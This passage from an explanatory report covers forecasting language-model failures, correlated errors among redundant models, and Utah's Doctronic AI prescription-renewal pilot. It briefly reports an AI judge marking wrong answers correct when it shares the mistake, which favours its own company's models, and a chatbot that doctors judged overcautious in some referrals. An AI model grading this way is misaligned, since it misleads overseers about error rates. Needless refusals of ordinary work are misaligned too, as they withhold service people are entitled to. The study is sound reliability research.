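The engineer would expect this model to fail and would know that logical reasoning was the cause. The engineer could not learn this from a model's average score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure does not separate the easy problems from the hard ones.

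Success becomes gradually less likely as the demands rise, so the comparison in the table is only approximate. For a more precise forecast, the researchers train a small program called an assessor on a model's past results. The assessor uses the demand levels of a new question and how easy the answer is to guess to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

Zhou and colleagues report that these assessors predicted success better than two alternatives that used the text of the question instead of the demand levels. The advantage was largest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, where an operator most needs a forecast. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also uses the demand levels to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

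ADeLe uses a language model to measure difficulty, and that model can rate a question wrongly. The scales also describe demands that people recognise, so a bus problem with a prime answer would probably receive the same levels as one whose answer has many divisors, and the forecast would not predict the rounding error.

### Forecasting single failures

The simplest way to forecast whether a model will fail is to ask it how confident it is. Dong and colleagues did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, before each model carried out a request. They measured how often a forecast ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect forecast scores 100%.

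| Source of the forecast | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 55% | 52% |
| How predictable the model found the wording of the request | 50% | 53% |
| A small program trained on the model's internal signals | 76% | 76% |

The models' stated confidence was almost useless. Their internal signals were informative, but Dong and colleagues say the program reading them was far from reliable. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which most commercial suppliers do not provide.

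A forecaster is useful if it lets the operator reject the right requests. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a model together with its forecaster, by the share of requests they must reject to keep the error rate within a chosen tolerance. Suppose an operator can tolerate errors in 2% of answers and tests two such pairs on 1,000 requests (the figures are illustrative):

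| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a forecaster | 100 | 200 |
| Requests the forecaster rejects | Any number | 300 |
| Errors among the remaining requests | Still about 10% | 10 out of 700, or 1.4% |
| Usable share of requests | None | 70% |

Model A is more accurate, but its forecaster does no better than chance, so rejecting the requests it flags does not lower the error rate on the rest. Model B makes twice as many errors, but its forecaster catches 190 of the 200, so the operator can use it for 70% of requests. Model B is therefore the better choice, although it would rank lower on accuracy alone.

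### Reliability of agents

The stakes are higher for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that a single success rate combines:

| Property | Question for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent succeed every time it repeats the same task? |
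| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording or surroundings change slightly? |
| Predictability | Can anyone tell in advance which tasks it will fail? |
| Safety | How much harm does a failure cause? |

The researchers tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

A model's consistency and robustness can differ considerably, even when it only answers a request. Llama-3.3-70B met the requirements in 92.1% of Dong and colleagues' original requests. It succeeded in all ten repetitions of a request 85.6% of the time, and in the original and all nine variants 71.0% of the time. Repeating each test without varying it would have missed much of the unreliability.

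Inconsistent systems can look excellent in a short trial. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on automating a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished but failed completely in at least one run. Three runs are too few to rule out such failures, because a system that fails completely one time in ten will show no complete failure in three runs 73% of the time.

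Repeating the same prompts cannot replace testing varied ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that a model with its randomness setting at zero gave unsafe responses about 5.5% of the time across 100 repetitions of each prompt. Broadwater treats each repetition as an independent trial. That average could arise if every prompt occasionally produced an unsafe response, or if about one prompt in 18 always did. In the second case, an operator could reduce failures by blocking those prompts, but would have to identify them first.

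None of these success rates measures harm. Two agents may have the same failure rate even if one fails to send emails and the other sends patients' records to the wrong address. An operator could limit the damage without predicting either error, for example by requiring a person to approve any message that contains medical data.

### What an engineer can do with a forecast

The best of these methods estimate the probability that a model will succeed on each request. An engineer has to check that these estimates are calibrated before using them to set a limit, because a method can correctly rank easy requests above hard ones and still greatly overestimate the probability of success on both.

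By the 3/n rule, this check requires testing many requests when failures must be rare. The engineer would also have to repeat it for each kind of request that matters, as when setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group.

A forecast may no longer hold after a model update. An engineer can keep ADeLe's demand levels, which describe the questions, but has to test the new version and retrain the assessor, because the ability levels and the assessor are specific to one model. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller set of questions that gives consistent ability levels at lower cost.

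Dong and colleagues' results show that an update can change how consistently a model performs. Llama-3.1-70B passed all ten variants of a request 57.1% of the time, while its successor of the same size, Llama-3.3-70B, did so 71.0% of the time. Even without a change of model, standing instructions from the operator to adopt a certain persona lowered the share of requests passed in all ten variants by up to 8.2%.

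## Models that fail together: why a second model is a weaker check than it seems

An operator who cannot predict which requests a model will get wrong could have a second model check every answer. Engineers call this redundancy and have long used it for parts that wear out. As with the two pumps in the aviation example, two units that each fail 1% of the time should both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. With three units and a majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least two fail together, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

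The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one unit does not make a failure in the other more likely. Even hardware failures are not always independent. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which a computer runs several separately written versions of a program and uses the majority result. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. A Swedish railway system also ran two programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed.

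### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to apply 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had checked much more thoroughly.

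The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, then given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and tested for only one. The students made these mistakes without any contact with one another, and the shared faults occurred in programs from both universities.

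### The criticism and the reply

In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes N-version programming as a disciplined process, with requirements for diversity, protocols for communication and rules that isolate the teams. He and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had instead measured casual work by students on a small problem, with too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

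In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The experiment with six programs counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and did not test for independence. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input if it is difficult for both. Independence was also rejected in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part.

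Another critic, Mark Joseph, pointed out that a voter accepts a wrong result only if the programs make the same error. If three programs give three different results, the voter can raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result when one is required has also failed. That is true of flight controls, which have to keep working, but a system that drafts legal memos can pass a disputed case to a person. For language models, it therefore matters how often two models give the same wrong answer, as well as how often both are wrong.

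In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs reduced failures from about 700 cases in a million for a single program to about 40, on average. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been only about one in a million, so a safety case that assumed independence would have been far too optimistic.

### Why separate work still produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a job that fail on input x. If an operator picks two of these programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

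probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty produces extra shared failures. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails 50% of the time overall. But both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent.

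The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. The table applies the formula to the failure rates from the earlier example of 10,000 requests, assuming that both models find the same requests hard:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Each model fails | Both models fail | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| Hard | 2% | 40% | 16% | 0.32% |
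| All | 100% | 1.0% | 0.32% | 0.32% |

Each model fails on 1% of requests, but the second model fails on 32% of the requests that the first gets wrong, because most of those are hard. Both models therefore fail on 0.32% of requests, about 32 times the 0.01% we would expect if their failures were independent.

A third model adds little. At least two of the three fail on 35% of the hard requests, so a majority vote lowers the overall error rate only from 1.0% to 0.7%. If failures were independent, it would fall to 0.03%. And if more than half of all the available models get a request wrong, adding models makes a wrong majority more likely. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes 17 with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee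 assume.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs an operator might pick. A particular pair can do much better than this average, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. How much a second language model helps therefore depends on how much its weaknesses overlap with the first model's, and researchers can measure that overlap.

### The same experiment with coding agents

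*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. Twenty-three models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, each wrote the anti-missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the main trial, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

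Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires each program to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Several programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three programming languages.

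Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest failed on an average of about 416 cases each, and none on more than 419. Voting thus removed nearly all the unusual mistakes, but it could not remove the common one when two members of a group had made it. The experiment covers only one specification, and Ron and colleagues note that the models' training data overlap.

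### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They took the results from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, counted only the questions that both had got wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
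|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column is a low standard, because one wrong option often draws more answers than the others, from people as well as models. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the official answers, which Vendrow and colleagues found in many older benchmarks. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

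When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. An operator who combines the two best models from different companies may therefore get less protection than expected. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

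Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The bias was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, since an error rate measured only by an automatic judge may be too low.

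On legal questions the agreement can be even higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't show which one.

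### Three models and 200 radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested majority voting on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. They formed four ensembles of three models each and counted the questions on which all three models chose the same wrong option.

When the models answered from memory, this happened on 5.9% of questions on average. The average error rate across all 34 models in the study was 26.5%. If three models with that error rate made mistakes independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would agree on the same wrong option even less often.

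Retrieval did not solve the problem. When the researchers added passages from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, the average rose slightly to 6.5%. The table converts the published percentages for three of the ensembles into numbers of questions:

| Ensemble | Wrong, from memory | Of these, unanimous | Wrong, with retrieval | Of these, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models from three developers | 27 | 9 | 28 | 11 |
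| High-capacity open models | 29 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | 40 | 15 | 35 | 11 |

The high-capacity ensemble gave 29 wrong answers from memory and 26 with retrieval. Its members disagreed on 15 of the 29 but only 8 of the 26, so disagreement was a weaker warning of error with retrieval. A likely reason is that all three models read the same passages, so an unhelpful passage could mislead them all. The differences amount to a few questions, and unanimous errors fell in the Qwen3 ensemble, so the results do not show that retrieval generally makes shared failures more common.

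Better information helped far more than voting did. When the models received a clinician's short explanation, with one distracting sentence added, unanimous errors in these three ensembles fell to three or four questions. But the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so we can't expect a real product to do as well. Asking one model the same question up to 20 times and taking its most common answer changed average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

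The dangerous errors were also concentrated on a few questions. When the models answered from memory, more than half of the 34 gave a potentially harmful answer on 15 of the 200 questions, and on two of those 15, all 34 were wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that adding models to a vote would do more harm than good on these questions. The study covers only open models and multiple-choice questions, so the rates may differ for the best commercial models and for free-text answers.

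### Checks that fail for other reasons

A check is most useful if the features of a request that mislead the model do not affect the check. Suppose an operator has a crude check that misses one error in ten, regardless of how hard the request is. With a model that fails on 1.0% of requests, this leaves undetected errors on 0.1% of them. The second model in the example above leaves 0.32%, although it is right 99% of the time. Several kinds of check are less closely tied to a language model's weaknesses:

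| Check | Errors it can catch | How an error can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Wrong arithmetic | The model enters the wrong numbers |
| Database | Invented cases, drugs or part numbers | The model names a real item that does not fit the question |
| Formal rule, such as a maximum dose | Values outside the limit | The value is wrong but within the limit |
| Person | Any error the person recognises | The question is hard for the person too |

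The first three do not predict probable text, so unusual wording or an obscure subject does not in itself make them less accurate. They lose some of this advantage if a language model prepares their input. For example, if the model misreads two doses, a calculator will correctly add the misread figures.

An operator can measure how well any check catches errors by running it on known errors from the first model instead of on random requests. By the 3/n rule, a check that catches all 30 out of 30 such errors probably misses fewer than one in ten. Collecting 30 errors from a model with a 1% error rate takes about 3,000 requests with verified answers. Those requests have to come from real use, since a check that catches 30 easy errors may still miss the hard ones.

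### Whether people miss the same errors

People's errors seem to overlap less with each other than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Neither figure measures how far a person's errors overlap with a model's.

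The 1986 experiment is a reason for caution, because people can share misunderstandings too. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. A student with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none wrote programs with faults that caused failures on the same inputs. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson also cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suggest that test designers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

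Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' survey supports the same conclusion for language models, since people often accepted wrong answers to hard questions, which models also get wrong most often. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a reviewer and a model that both get worse as questions get harder will share more failures than you would expect from their average error rates. A person is probably better at catching a model's odd mistakes on easy questions, where the error is obvious to anyone who looks.

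None of these studies compared the errors that people and a second model missed when reviewing the same answers. An operator could make this comparison by inserting known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which cases are tests, and giving the same cases to the second model.

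## Prescription renewal in Utah: written limits for a medical AI in service

An operator can give a model one narrow task and have people check its decisions, instead of trying to predict which requests it will get wrong. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a New York company whose chatbot, built on language models, renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The patient pays $4 and answers the chatbot's questions, and the system either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a January 2026 Politico report, called this the first known US effort to rely on AI alone for renewals. But in the first phase, which was still running seven months later, a doctor has had to approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

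Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but since 2024 the state has had an office that can suspend such rules for companies testing AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, though its heading still says "draft". The agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the office can end it at any time. It waives only certain state rules, so federal law still applies and patients keep their right to sue.

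### What the agreement permits

The system may renew 192 listed products, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

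The last exclusion is doubtful. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. The same memorandum proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. Ibuprofen and naproxen are also on the list, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that the scheme excludes pain drugs.

Each request goes through four checks:

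1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.

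A doctor must also take over if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a doctor.

Doctronic must report monthly how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also pass on complaints and any harm it learns of, but the agreement does not require it to contact patients afterwards to check whether they were harmed. A patient who bled while taking a renewed blood thinner would probably go to an emergency department, which might never tell the company.

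The agreement does not require insurance. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the programme has malpractice insurance, but the company's terms of service claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, said the courts had not yet worked out who is responsible for an AI's mistakes.

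### The first 250 patients

The signed text requires review of only the first 250 patients in the whole programme. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. With nine classes on the drug list, the reported rule would have meant at least 2,250 reviews before full automation.

If doctors found no errors in 250 cases, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%. Under the signed rule, that limit applies only to the whole mix of drugs, whereas under the reported rule it would have applied to each class. Five of the listed drugs prevent blood clots. If one patient in 50 asks for one of these, the first 250 patients will include about five of them, and even if all five decisions are correct, the upper limit for that group is 45%. A drug taken by one patient in 250 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.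 Even 250 cases in each class would provide little evidence about rare patients within a class, such as people with failing kidneys.

For the next 1,000 patients, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision after the prescription has gone out. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. The state can change the protocol in writing, but in April it still described a clinician reviewing prescriptions soon after they were issued.

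The agreement also lists the rates that Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often it agrees with doctors, but sets no acceptable values for them. A manufacturer testing a pump would normally set the pass mark before the test.

### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May. Doctronic's own physicians had judged the cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small without giving its size. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests:

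| The AI's decision | Requests | The reviewing doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | Agreed in about 655; wanted more information in about 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | Agreed in about 193; thought it overcautious in about 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the AI's renewals, so neither accepted about 22 of the 720. These may not be errors, because the doctor may only have wanted a laboratory result that turned out to be normal. But the second review could only raise the acceptance rate, since it covered the renewals the first doctor had questioned and not the 655 already approved.

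The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a fairer comparison, but the doctors judged from information the AI had collected. A doctor reading the conversation can see that the chatbot didn't ask about bleeding, but not that the patient misunderstood a question.

In the third phase, the 22 disputed renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. A 5–10% sample would include one or two of them.

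After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside security testers had found possible weaknesses that users could exploit by deliberately manipulating the system. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

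### The 99.2% agreement rate

Doctronic's application to the state relied on a different study, which compared the AI with the board-certified clinicians who handled 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's eight authors.

The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 visits. In at least 91 visits, therefore, the two disagreed about the most likely illness but the study still counted their treatment plans as aligned. This can be reasonable, because several viral infections call for the same rest and fluids, but the measure can also miss a wrong diagnosis.

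Urgent care also differs from renewal because the patient comes with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. The 91% first-review agreement in Utah is therefore much more relevant than the 99.2% for urgent care.

### Objections and changes

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that each refill requires a new assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

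The state refused the next day. It argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. That argument applies only to the first phase, and the board was mainly worried about what would follow. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

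The state did tighten the limits. In May, its AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding safeguards for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone. The office decided not to require access to a patient's medical records. Doctronic would have to recommend sharing the records or having a free video appointment with a clinician, but patients could decline both. The slides for the board show that one drug has been removed and that the rules on records and liability have changed.

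The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent studies of whether the system misses clinically important problems, which the published percentages do not measure.

### Federal limits and model updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, according to their intended use. The intended use is what the maker means the product to do, for which patients and in what circumstances, as shown by its labels, advertising and design. For example, in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorised use covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specifies one model of camera. The maker must provide evidence for that use, and a major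 change to it requires a new review.

Since December 2022, US law has let device makers agree on future software updates with the FDA through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, sets the tests and pass marks for each, and assesses the risks. If an update passes, the maker can release it without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

A plan for Doctronic's system might require each new version to decide 3,000 stored cases that doctors had already judged, without wrongly renewing any prescription. Stored conversations would not be enough, because a new version might ask different questions and get different answers.

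Utah's agreement provides for regular updates and for feeding results back into training, but it does not require Doctronic to repeat the first phase, or any other test, after a change. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it overcautious. Some of the 193 requests that it rightly passed to a doctor might then be approved as well, and the 91% agreement rate would describe a version no longer in use. Even a small change can matter. Salem and colleagues found that new instructions alone pushed a model past its error limit. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello similarly warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

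Intended use is harder to define for generative AI because a label can restrict a chatbot's purpose but not what people type into it. In November 2025, the FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression.

The FDA has so far left Doctronic to the state. It told Politico that the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts believe the software falls under the FDA's authority. Utah's agreement leaves the question open and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal approval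 it needs. The rules on intended use and planned updates apply only if the FDA treats the software as a device.

### A narrow task with an open conversation

The scheme has all four parts of an operating envelope, at least on paper:

| Part | What Utah has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | A drug list, renewals only, existing prescriptions | Few measurable limits on the patient's health |
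| Evidence | Doctors' reviews | Small sample, company reviewers, no pass mark |
| Detecting a departure | Identity, bottle and pharmacy checks, then questions | New health problems appear mainly in the patient's answers |
| Safe response | A doctor takes over | Works only if the system recognises the need |

The stated conditions are the strongest part, because ordinary software can check a drug and dose against a list. The evidence is limited, but more cases and independent reviewers could improve it. Detection is the weakest part, and more cases of the same kind would not fix it.

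Suppose a woman who has recently become pregnant asks to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list. The drug can harm a fetus, but her identity, bottle and pharmacy record are all in order. The system can find out about the pregnancy only by asking her, which works only if she knows she is pregnant. It also cannot measure her blood pressure, which a pharmacist can do, as a source quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out. Doctronic has another language model review every conversation, but that model relies on the same answers and may make the same mistakes.

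Supporters argue that limits can work for renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) notes that most renewals are low-risk and that the patient already has experience with the drug. The system's main choices are to renew or to pass the case to a doctor, so it cannot invent a new treatment, and passing a case on usually only causes a delay. In most states, pharmacists can already give emergency refills from pharmacy records alone, and Utah allows them to give a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The state office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed, although difficulty getting a renewal accounts for only some of those deaths.

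The office also concedes that the comparison with pharmacists is incomplete, because pharmacists see the patient and may know them. It acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats. A wrongful renewal can be reversed only if someone notices it before it does serious harm.

Critics object to treating the conversation as a formality. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that renewal often requires individual judgement about side effects, overdue tests and new medicines. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. Someone then has to decide whether the drug caused it. The list limits the drugs to 192, but patients can describe their symptoms in any words, and the decision may depend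 on what they say.

The state's proposal for blood thinners would reduce that risk. Before each refill, the system would ask fixed questions about bruising, blood in the urine, other medicines and planned operations, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file, which would give the system a measured quantity to check, like the air temperature around a pump. A renewal service could work largely from a form, with the language model explaining the questions in the patient's own language, whereas replacing free text with menus would have made the aircraft-maintenance assistant pointless. The service would still depend on the patient to mention any symptom not on the form, and on the model to recognise that it matters.
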